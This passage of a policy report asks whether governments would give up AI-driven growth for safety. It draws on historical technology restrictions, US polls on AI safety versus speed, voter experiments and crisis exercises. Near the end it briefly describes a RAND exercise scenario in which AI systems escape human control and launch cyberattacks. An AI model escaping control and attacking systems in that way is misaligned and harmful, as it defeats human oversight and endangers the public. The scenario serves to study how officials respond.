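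AI could put far more income at stake than trade does, but this would deter leaders from war only if war would end AI-driven growth. The most advanced chips now come largely from Taiwan, so a war there would be extremely expensive for both the United States and China. If each country could make its own chips, they would have less reason to avoid such a war.

Gartzke describes another source of peace among rich countries that AI might erode. An invader cannot force skilled workers to be creative, so conquering an economy built on knowledge brings little profit. If AI systems did the creative work, an invader might hope to capture the machines, though the defenders could destroy them first.

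Much would depend on how each government expected the gains to be divided. By Copeland's reasoning, a state would have more reason to keep the peace if it expected to share in AI growth than if it expected its rival to shut it out. In Gartzke's view, better forecasts would not remove the difficulty, because if both governments correctly foresee that one will gain more, the one that gains less has reason to be afraid. Two governments that each wrongly expect to gain more could stay at peace, at least until one of them discovers its mistake.

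## Past cases in which governments gave up income for safety

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology because they, or their voters, thought it dangerous. These decisions resemble the choice about AI more than decisions about war do, because the danger came from the technology itself and the restriction cost money at home. Five facts about each case matter most: how much income was at stake, how visible the harm was, whether people had a substitute, whether a rival stood to gain, and whether the restriction lasted.

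### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments, such as putting genes for toxins into bacteria. Laboratories seem to have complied. The pause ended in February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work with precautions. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed most of them over the next several years as no evidence of harm appeared.

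Nobody was selling products made with recombinant DNA in 1974, so the pause in research cost almost no income. Scientists also started the pause themselves, and the government followed.

The rules came under more strain once a product was close. In 1978, several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Harvard researchers flew to a British military laboratory to work under the strict containment the American rules required. Genentech, a young company, built its insulin gene from chemicals, which the rules treated more leniently, and won the race. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union, whose scientists had attended Asilomar, was secretly setting up a weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

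### Nuclear power

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a report by the research group AI Impacts, estimates what several countries gave up by restricting nuclear power. According to the report, American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts blames increasingly strict safety rules, especially changes that regulators made during construction. If the United States got another fifth of its electricity from cheaper reactors instead of coal, it would save about $16 billion a year, or less than 0.1% of GDP. If the reactors replaced natural gas, the direct saving would be close to zero.

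The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 can't explain all of this. Costs were already rising, and utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactor orders because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. AI Impacts is unsure why the regulators behaved as they did. No president or Congress decided to stop building reactors, so the American case provides little evidence about what elected leaders would knowingly give up.

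Germany deliberately gave up nuclear power. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors, which produced a little over a fifth of its electricity. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, she closed the oldest reactors within days, and parliament voted overwhelmingly to close the rest by 2022. AI Impacts cites a study by the economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, who estimated that closing about half of the reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, also under 0.1% of GDP. Coal plants ran more, and the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, those deaths amount to a loss of $11 billion a year, far more than the lost income.

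On these figures, Germany gave up income and became less safe. Its government responded to a danger that voters could see, while few people noticed the deaths from coal.

Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, when 94% voted against new reactors. In 2008, an Italian government that wanted to build reactors estimated that the first decision had cost more than €50 billion. Like Italy, France was short of oil, but it turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. The French government announced its plan without a public or parliamentary debate. The contrast suggests that who decides can matter as much as the economics.

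Several countries have since changed course. Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima but began restarting some in 2015. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Sweden, which voted for a phase-out in 1980, now plans new reactors. Russia's invasion of Ukraine strengthened the case for nuclear power in Europe by making imported gas expensive and unreliable. Germany still closed its last reactors in April 2023, only a few months later than planned.

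### Genetically modified crops

Between 1998 and 2004, a group of member states blocked the European Union from approving any new genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for many gene-edited crops.

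Researchers at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that the restrictions cost European farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year, less than 0.01% of the EU's GDP. Nobody had shown that the approved crops made people ill. But mad cow disease had recently destroyed much of the public's trust in official assurances about food, and shoppers could buy ordinary crops instead.

The EU continued to import large amounts of genetically modified soya for its livestock, which would have been expensive to replace. This suggests that governments remained cautious where caution cost little. They may also have wanted to protect European farmers from foreign competitors, so their caution can't be attributed to safety alone.

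### The ozone layer and the climate

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and other researchers soon traced it to CFCs. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreed to phase them out. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0.

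The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared the official American estimates. The estimated total cost to the United States was $21 billion, about 0.5% of one year's GDP at the time. The estimated benefits were nearly $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer over many generations. By the same estimates, the United States would still have gained almost $1.4 trillion if it had cut its CFCs alone. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that a favourable study by the president's economic advisers helped to overcome resistance within the Reagan administration. This is consistent with a growth motive, because officials who want growth should resist a restriction less when they learn that it is cheap.

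CFC makers had no complete set of substitutes ready. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for them in the early 1980s and resumed it once regulation looked likely. The treaty also limited trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a country had little to gain by refusing.

The climate talks of the 1990s followed a similar plan but failed in the Senate before they finished. In July 1997, senators voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that bound rich countries without setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators completed that December, set no limits for China or India. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing both of the resolution's objections.

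Estimates of the treaty's cost varied widely. In 1998, Clinton's economic advisers expected it to cost about 0.1% of GDP a year if countries could trade emission permits freely. The government's Energy Information Administration estimated that it could cost as much as 4.2% of GDP in 2010 if the United States made all the cuts at home. Sunstein used estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that put the cost to the United States at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. Later research has generally found larger damage from climate change, but senators in 1997 had reason to think the treaty would cost Americans more than it benefited them.

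The resolution combined the growth motive with fear of competitors, and it is impossible to tell from a single vote how much each mattered. Later events provide a little more evidence. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, China set a climate target, though a loose one, and the United States joined. Donald Trump then withdrew the United States in his first term and again in his second, citing economic costs and unfair advantages for China. China's participation removed one objection but did not secure lasting American support.

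### Covid-19 lockdowns

During the lockdowns of 2020, governments accepted the largest short-run loss of output for safety in modern peacetime. World output fell by about 3% that year and British output by about 10%. In India, which imposed one of the strictest lockdowns, output between April and June was 24% lower than a year earlier.

Government orders caused only part of these losses. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare neighbouring American counties with different rules. They found that visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and that legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. A study of bank transactions found that spending fell by 29% in Denmark, which locked down early, and by 25% in Sweden, which mostly did not.

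Governments also borrowed heavily to compensate people. Real disposable income in the United States rose in 2020 because of relief payments, even as output fell. The lockdowns show that voters will tolerate a large loss of output for a while, but many didn't feel it as a loss of income. Most governments lifted their strictest rules within months. China kept its strict rules until December 2022 and dropped them soon after protests in several cities.

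The same governments passed up early human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first Covid challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

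### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

In the late eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers. Samuel Slater evaded the ban in 1789 by memorizing the designs and sailing to America. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the historian David Jeremy, who found that people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

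Britain used this measure to keep foreign competitors from using the machines and had no wish to slow their use at home. When workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent thousands of troops to protect the factories. The case shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from others, but it isn't evidence of whether a government would restrict its own use of one.

### Comparing the cases

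| Case | Income at stake | Visible harm | Substitute | Gain to a rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing pause, 1974 | Almost none yet | None | Other experiments | Small in business; possible in weapons | Pause lasted seven months; later rules soon relaxed |
| US nuclear rules, from the 1970s | Under 0.1% of GDP a year | One famous accident | Coal and gas | Little | Lasted for decades |
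| German nuclear exit, 2011 | Under 0.1% of GDP a year | Accident abroad | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Little | Completed in 2023 |
| EU limits on modified crops, from 1998 | Under 0.01% of GDP a year | None shown | Ordinary crops | Foreign farmers | Lasted; now loosening |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About 0.5% of one year's US GDP in total | Ozone hole | Expected within years | Little | Lasted and became stricter |
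| Covid-19 lockdowns, 2020 | Several percent of GDP, partly from the rules | Mass deaths | Remote work for some | Little | Mostly months |
| US refusal of Kyoto, 1997–2001 | Estimates from 0.1% to 4.2% of GDP a year | Gradual warming | Expensive at the time | China and India exempt | Never adopted |
| British machinery export ban | Foreign sales of machines | Not a safety measure | Smuggled and copied machines | The reason for the ban | Failed; repealed in 1843 |

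Every restriction in the table that lasted for decades cost roughly a thousandth of national income or less each year. The only very expensive restriction was brief and came while people were dying in large numbers. No lasting restriction gave a military rival an obvious advantage.

Visible harm helped bring about restrictions, but Europe restricted genetically modified crops without it. A substitute was available or expected in nearly every case where the restriction lasted, though Italy gave up nuclear power despite having little fuel of its own. Eight cases can't show which condition matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, the Kyoto Protocol looked more expensive than the Montreal Protocol, had worse substitutes and exempted more competitors, and any of these might have been enough to make it fail.

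### Research on resisted temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have profited from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. That definition fits a drug company better than a government protecting its own citizens. The project also set out to find cases of restraint, so it shows that restraint is possible but not how often it happens. The dispute over Copeland's sample of crises raised the same problem.

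AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce those norms. A company that infected volunteers against medical ethics would risk far more than a fine. Scientists have unusual influence while a technology is new, as Berg's letter showed. Limits on use can also slow a technology's development, because builders have fewer chances to learn to make it cheaper and safer. This seems to have happened with American reactors after about 1970.

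The paper observes that the public blames regulators when they approve something that goes wrong, but few people notice the benefits of products that regulators reject. An agency with the power to approve AI systems might therefore restrict them more than any elected leader intended. That risk would give companies a strong reason to prevent governments from creating such an agency.

The value of some of these temptations is uncertain. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet artificially, such as by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, would bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of at most $10 billion. But the geoengineering study in its *Resisted Technological Temptation* series finds that the net benefits "seem marginal", apparently for the oil companies that might pay for it. Whoever paid for the cooling could not charge the whole world for it. AI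 Impacts says this uncertainty about who would profit is the biggest reason to doubt its cases.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* nevertheless cites several of these cases as proof that existing institutions can hold back a technology for a long time. A commenter replied that AI pays off much sooner than nuclear power. A company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians would find it harder to win support for strict rules. The commenter thought public reaction to AI accidents might still change this.

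### Has a government ever restrained a technology worth a tenfold rise in output?

Mechanize, a company that Erdil and Besiroglu helped found and that aims to automate all work, has argued most strongly against restraint. In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Drago quotes its argument that people can restrict nuclear energy because coal, oil and gas are close substitutes, but fail to prevent technologies that offer overwhelming economic or military advantages. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the table gives some support to its point about substitutes.

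Drago answers that the theory is unfalsifiable, because if people restrain a technology, the theory's defenders can say that the technology's advantage must not have been decisive. He also argues that governments can create substitutes, as they did by subsidising wind and solar power long before these could compete with coal. The case of CFCs supports this second point, since the threat of regulation helped to bring about substitutes.

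Erdil and Besiroglu accept that few technologies, if any, have ever been capable of raising output tenfold. They suggest early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution as the closest comparisons, but no single machine came near a tenfold gain. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that even steam power, at its peak after 1850, added only about 0.4 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. Probably nobody has ever restrained a technology that could raise output tenfold, but this is weak evidence that nobody could, because there have been so few cases.

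Governments act on the gains they expect, so past promises matter as well as results. In 1954, Lewis Strauss, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Free electricity would save Americans about $400 billion a year at recent prices, or less than 2% of GDP, not counting any new industries it made possible. So even the most extravagant promise about nuclear power was small compared with the forecasts for AI.

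Qing China may be a closer comparison than Britain. In 1877, Chinese officials bought the country's first commercial railway, which a British company had built without permission, and tore it up. These and other officials feared foreign control, lost jobs and disturbed graves. China built few railways until Japan defeated it in 1895, after which the government pursued them in earnest. A large country thus refused part of industrialisation for nearly two decades, but military defeat made the refusal hard to sustain. However, the officials could not have known how rich industrial countries would become, so they were not knowingly giving up a tenfold gain.

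In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that AI's effect on growth would create pressure against regulation perhaps unlike any that earlier restrictions had withstood, though he admitted it was hard to be confident either way. Clancy objected that this argument assumes very powerful AI and then adds a theory of how it would change politics. He thought the past cases would be a better guide if AI raised growth by only a percentage point or two.

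### Why AI may be different

Companies can capture AI's profits more easily than the benefits of most technologies in the table, so they have more reason to lobby against restrictions. When AI Impacts compared its cases with AI in 2023, it put annual funding for AI at about $100 billion. Anthropic's recent computing agreements alone are worth up to five times as much, though presumably over several years.

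The lost gains would also be easier to see than in Germany, where few people notice that their electricity might have been cheaper. Many Americans would notice if a restriction on AI cut the value of their savings.

AI restrictions as effective as those on nuclear power might still fail. Italy's voters avoided accidents at Italian reactors even though France kept building its own, but AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. AI restrictions would also be harder to enforce, because a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

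The largest difference between these cases and AI is rivalry. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects domestic regulation to be much easier than restraint between countries. He points out that two rivals may each prefer to go slowly if the other does, since a catastrophe would badly harm both. The Montreal Protocol was an easier case because the United States expected to gain even if it acted alone.

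Carlsmith cites the Second World War, in which the Allies spent about $6 trillion in today's money, as proof that countries can make an enormous effort when the stakes are high enough. But the Allies spent that money to defeat an enemy, so the war is better evidence that governments will give up income to beat a rival than that they will do so to cooperate with a rival in holding back a technology.

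Some differences between AI and these cases favour restraint. AI depends on specialised chips, which governments can control, and its possible harm is much larger than anything feared from modified crops. A government that believed in a 10% chance of extinction would have far more reason to act than Merkel had in 2011.

Her decision, like most of the restrictions that voters demanded, followed a disaster that frightened people but left society able to respond. AI might cause a similar accident, and governments might then act as quickly as Germany did. But if the first serious accident were irreversible, governments would have to act before it happened, without a visible disaster to make voters demand restrictions.

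## Surveys, experiments and exercises with voters and officials

Leaders who restricted AI before any serious accident would have to defend the cost of preventing something that never happened. Election results show how voters have treated leaders who took preventive measures in other fields. Since 2025, pollsters have also repeatedly asked Americans to choose between making AI safe and developing it quickly.

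### What voters reward

Faster growth usually helps a government stay in office. Using data on US presidential elections since 1916, the Yale economist Ray Fair estimates that an extra percentage point of growth per person in the election year adds about two-thirds of a point to the vote share of the president's party. A restriction that took 0.3 points off that growth would lower the party's share by about 0.2 points, which would matter only in a very close election. Fair's data include no AI boom, so his estimate can't show how voters would treat a president who gave one up.

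The pattern is less regular across countries. Brender and Drazen (2008) compared elections in 74 democracies between 1960 and 2003 and found that growth improved a leader's chances of re-election only in poorer countries and new democracies. Voters in rich countries rewarded low inflation instead. If they still do, a leader might gain votes by restricting data centres that people blame for higher electricity bills.

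Voters may also compare their economy with those of other countries. Kayser and Peress (2012) found that voters reward a government for outperforming other countries, but Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville (2021) re-examined this and found little support. If Kayser and Peress are right, leaders would lose fewer votes from a joint restriction than from a unilateral one, even if neither country feared the other's army.

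Autocrats have reason to care about growth too. Londregan and Poole (1990) studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that slow growth made a coup more likely. Li and Zhou (2005) found that Chinese provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted. But Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found that, in the top ranks of the Communist Party, connections helped officials' careers and growth did not. China's rulers may still want growth to keep the regime stable, even if it does little for individual officials' careers.

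Voters seem to give governments much less credit for preparing for disasters than for providing relief afterwards. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness.

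Voters can stay grateful for disaster relief for years. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011) found that the German government's aid after the 2002 Elbe flood raised the ruling party's vote in the affected districts by about 7 percentage points, and that about a quarter of this gain remained at the next election.

Voters may have sensible reasons for ignoring prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019) point out that people can see that a flooded town needs help, but can't easily tell whether a flood barrier is necessary or a favour to a builder. A president who restricted AI would face the same suspicion. But few voters hear about preparedness grants, while a national limit on AI would be front-page news. Healy and Malhotra's result is therefore a better guide to precautions that get little publicity, such as paying for safety tests, than to a pause.

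### Polls on safety and speed

In 2025, Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological leadership. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI, even if that slowed development. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Most Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%) preferred keeping the rules.

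Later pollsters worded their questions differently and got similar answers. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describe two polls of registered voters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives results for likely voters, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026.

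| Source | Date and sample | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data-security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
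| Balara | May 2026, 1,002 voters | Put protecting the public first | Put promoting innovation first | 80% to 19% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| The Straits Times | September 2026, 1,277 adults | Make sure AI develops safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |

Only a large error would overturn results like these, but it is less clear what people are agreeing to. Gallup's question combines AI safety with data security, which many people want for other reasons. It is also worded as keeping rules, so the cautious answer sounds like no change. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a week or a decade. No question in the table mentions lost income.

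Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% did. This helps to explain why *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, found 64% in favour of an immediate one. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, which leaves about a third with no view.

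Polls disagree about how concern over AI varies with age. The AI Policy Institute found that older voters were much more worried about AI than younger ones (73% of those 65 and over, against 41% of those under 35). A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. The questions differed, and the AI Policy Institute recruited people who had signed up for online surveys, so either poll could be misleading about age. Both polls found a general preference for caution.

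### When pollsters mention China

Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for their country to lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. The total, 77%, is close to the 79% who told Gallup that it was important to have more advanced AI than other countries. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to say so as those under 30. Three times as many people thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was.

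Wanting their country to lead in AI doesn't seem to stop people from wanting rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of the 2,702 voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even when told that these might hand the lead to China. In an earlier survey by the same polling company, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports similarly mixed views from a poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026. People wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A government could satisfy both wishes only if China also slowed down, or if the American lead were large enough to survive a slowdown.

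Asking the same people before and after mentioning China is more informative. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, did this in or before 2024. At first, 66% of Americans favoured limits on rapid AI development and 19% favoured speed. After they considered that China might become the world leader in AI, 50% favoured limits and 33% favoured speed.

Gallup found a similar change on a military question. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53% would support it and 32% oppose it.

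In both polls, the thought of a rival raised support for speed or weapons by 14 percentage points and lowered support for the other side by 16. This turned a minority for weapons into a majority, since opinion there was close, but a majority still favored limits on AI in general. People who have just heard one argument may also exaggerate how far it has persuaded them, and in a real debate they would hear replies.

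CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before asking their view. One argument against was that enemies who kept such weapons could gain an advantage. Even so, 74% favoured a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024, with little difference between the parties. If Americans supported such weapons only because rivals might build them, they would have reason to support a ban that bound everyone.

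Voters may still doubt that a ban would work. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. In Fox News' May 2026 poll, voters split almost evenly on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%).

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025. The results help a little to separate the two motives. On a scale of 0 to 10, 72% of people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. The correlation between the two answers was 0.56, so they overlap only partly. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that people who knew AI better cared more about American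 leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many people value the lead for the opportunities AI brings, while worry about China comes from wider feelings about that country.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents in the same survey rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. Among people who named an institution they would trust to run such systems, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Those most worried about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. A president who wanted an international agreement would therefore have the most trouble with these voters.

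### Jobs and prices

Many voters think AI will take their jobs, so they expect caution about AI to protect their income. Questions that set safety against growth rest on the assumption that voters expect caution to reduce it. In June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier.

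A larger Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters ended on 5 October 2026. In it, 84% called AI a threat to American workers, while 74% said the same of competition from foreign workers and 60% of illegal immigration, according to World Journal's *美國民調：多數選民認為川普政府與國會未認真看待AI風險*. About 62% thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future. Stricter regulation had the support of 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans.

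Fear for jobs is also more common than fear of extinction. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk that it would wipe out humanity (reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

The Associated Press and NORC asked people how important various aims should be to the government. About 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control as highly important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated growing the economy as highly important, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. People who rate workers and the economy highly may want AI restricted to protect incomes. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) found that majorities supported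 regulation to ensure economic stability (61%) and public safety (68%).

Support for restrictions is therefore weak evidence that voters would sacrifice growth, because they may not expect to share in it. However, in Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, more people expected AI to improve the national economy than to worsen it. If AI began to raise most people's pay, the same voters might find a pause much less attractive.

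Data centres raise several of these worries at once. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters would limit their construction. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was to allow them without AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative was to allow them with safeguards. The safeguards included both retraining for workers and protection against extreme risks, so the result doesn't show which of them reduced support for a ban.

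None of these polls included a price for restricting AI, and polls on climate change have found that price matters a lot. In a 2018 survey by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago, more than half of Americans said they would pay an extra dollar a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but fewer than a third would pay ten dollars. People would not be billed for an AI restriction, so they might hardly notice its cost unless share prices fell.

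### Experiments on voters

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between AI regulation proposals whose features varied at random. Single questions push people to pick a side, whereas this design lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety. Governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply nationally or internationally.

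People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This effect was about four times that of either of the proposals' other two features. Both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs. These figures imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed.

That margin is much narrower than in the American polls. The innovation option didn't mention any loss of protection, and people could favour a package for its other features. Lundgren and Tallberg also kept respondents who failed an attention check. Their careless answers would pull any result towards an even split, but the findings held when these respondents were excluded.

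The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth that comes from technology. This is a plausible interpretation of the differences between countries, but the experiment did not test it, because the options did not differ in how much growth they offered. Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules, while Americans had no clear preference between the two.

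The experiment also did not vary what a rival would do. An early study, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, came closer by showing Americans different messages about an AI arms race. Most had little effect, but a warning about the dangers of such a race produced a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Messages about rivalry can therefore raise or lower support for such investment, depending on whether they stress the risk of losing the race or the dangers of racing.

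Promises of benefits can also weaken support for rules. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of their 2,142 American participants that AI would help the environment. Those participants became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for using AI. A promise of higher income might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

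Experiments on climate agreements have varied the two conditions that matter most for AI, which are the cost and whether other countries do their part. Bechtel and Scheve (2013) asked thousands of people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between treaties. Higher costs for households reduced support, and participation by more countries raised it. But Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) found that support for the Paris Agreement among Americans and Chinese hardly fell when they learned that other countries might break their promises. People seem to prefer that other countries share the sacrifice, but they don't always insist on it. They might insist more with AI, because cheating on an AI treaty could give a country a military lead, while cheating on a climate treaty doesn't.

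### What officials think

Officials, who make the decisions, may not share their voters' views. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, highly educated and well-paid managers and professionals favoured safety less strongly than other people. Few of them would have held public office, but politicians and their advisers often come from this group.

Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI, and support among Republican officials grew from a minority to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Local officials don't negotiate with China or answer for national growth, so they face little of the pressure that might change a president's mind about oversight.

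Lucas, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2024) interviewed nearly 1,000 politicians in 11 countries and found that they saw voters as far less interested in policy than citizens saw themselves. A politician with this view may expect no reward for preventing an AI disaster, regardless of poll results, and that expectation would be reasonable if Healy and Malhotra are right.

Past investment could also affect the decision. Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than ordinary citizens to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent so much on it. For the same reason, a government that has staked its reputation on an AI boom might find it hard to stop.

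Researchers have tested how voters' views affect politicians' decisions to use force more often than they have tested the effect of lost trade. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to approve a hypothetical military operation when told that the public favoured it. Kleinberg and Fordham (2013) used records of the US House of Representatives to study trade, and found that members whose districts competed with Chinese imports were more willing to support hostile measures against China than members whose districts exported. This evidence is observational, and sponsoring a bill is a much smaller step than starting a war. But it suggests that politicians consider who gains and loses from trade as well as how much trade there is. AI growth that enriched only a few districts might therefore restrain Congress less than the national total would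 suggest.

### Crisis exercises

Unlike surveys, exercises give officials opponents and a deadline. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams act as governments and technology companies. They decide what to research, which rules to adopt and whom to cooperate with, while their rivals do the same. Players have come from government, industry and universities.

Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) describe patterns that the game's organisers noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising. International agreements often emerged, but players had trouble making them last, and hackers could upset any team's lead by stealing AI systems. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. These patterns fit the models of rival states, but the organisers designed the game with similar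 ideas in mind. The account also relies on their recollections rather than controlled comparisons, and it doesn't measure how much growth any team gave up.

RAND's "Day After" exercises use a method it developed in the 1990s for nuclear crises. Officials, former officials and other specialists act as the president's senior advisers just after a shock. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario (2025), the shock was a wave of cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped human control. Much of the discussion was about who or what was responsible, since a foreign government and a runaway program call for different responses. The players had to manage an emergency, so the exercise can't show whether they would have accepted slower growth to prevent it.

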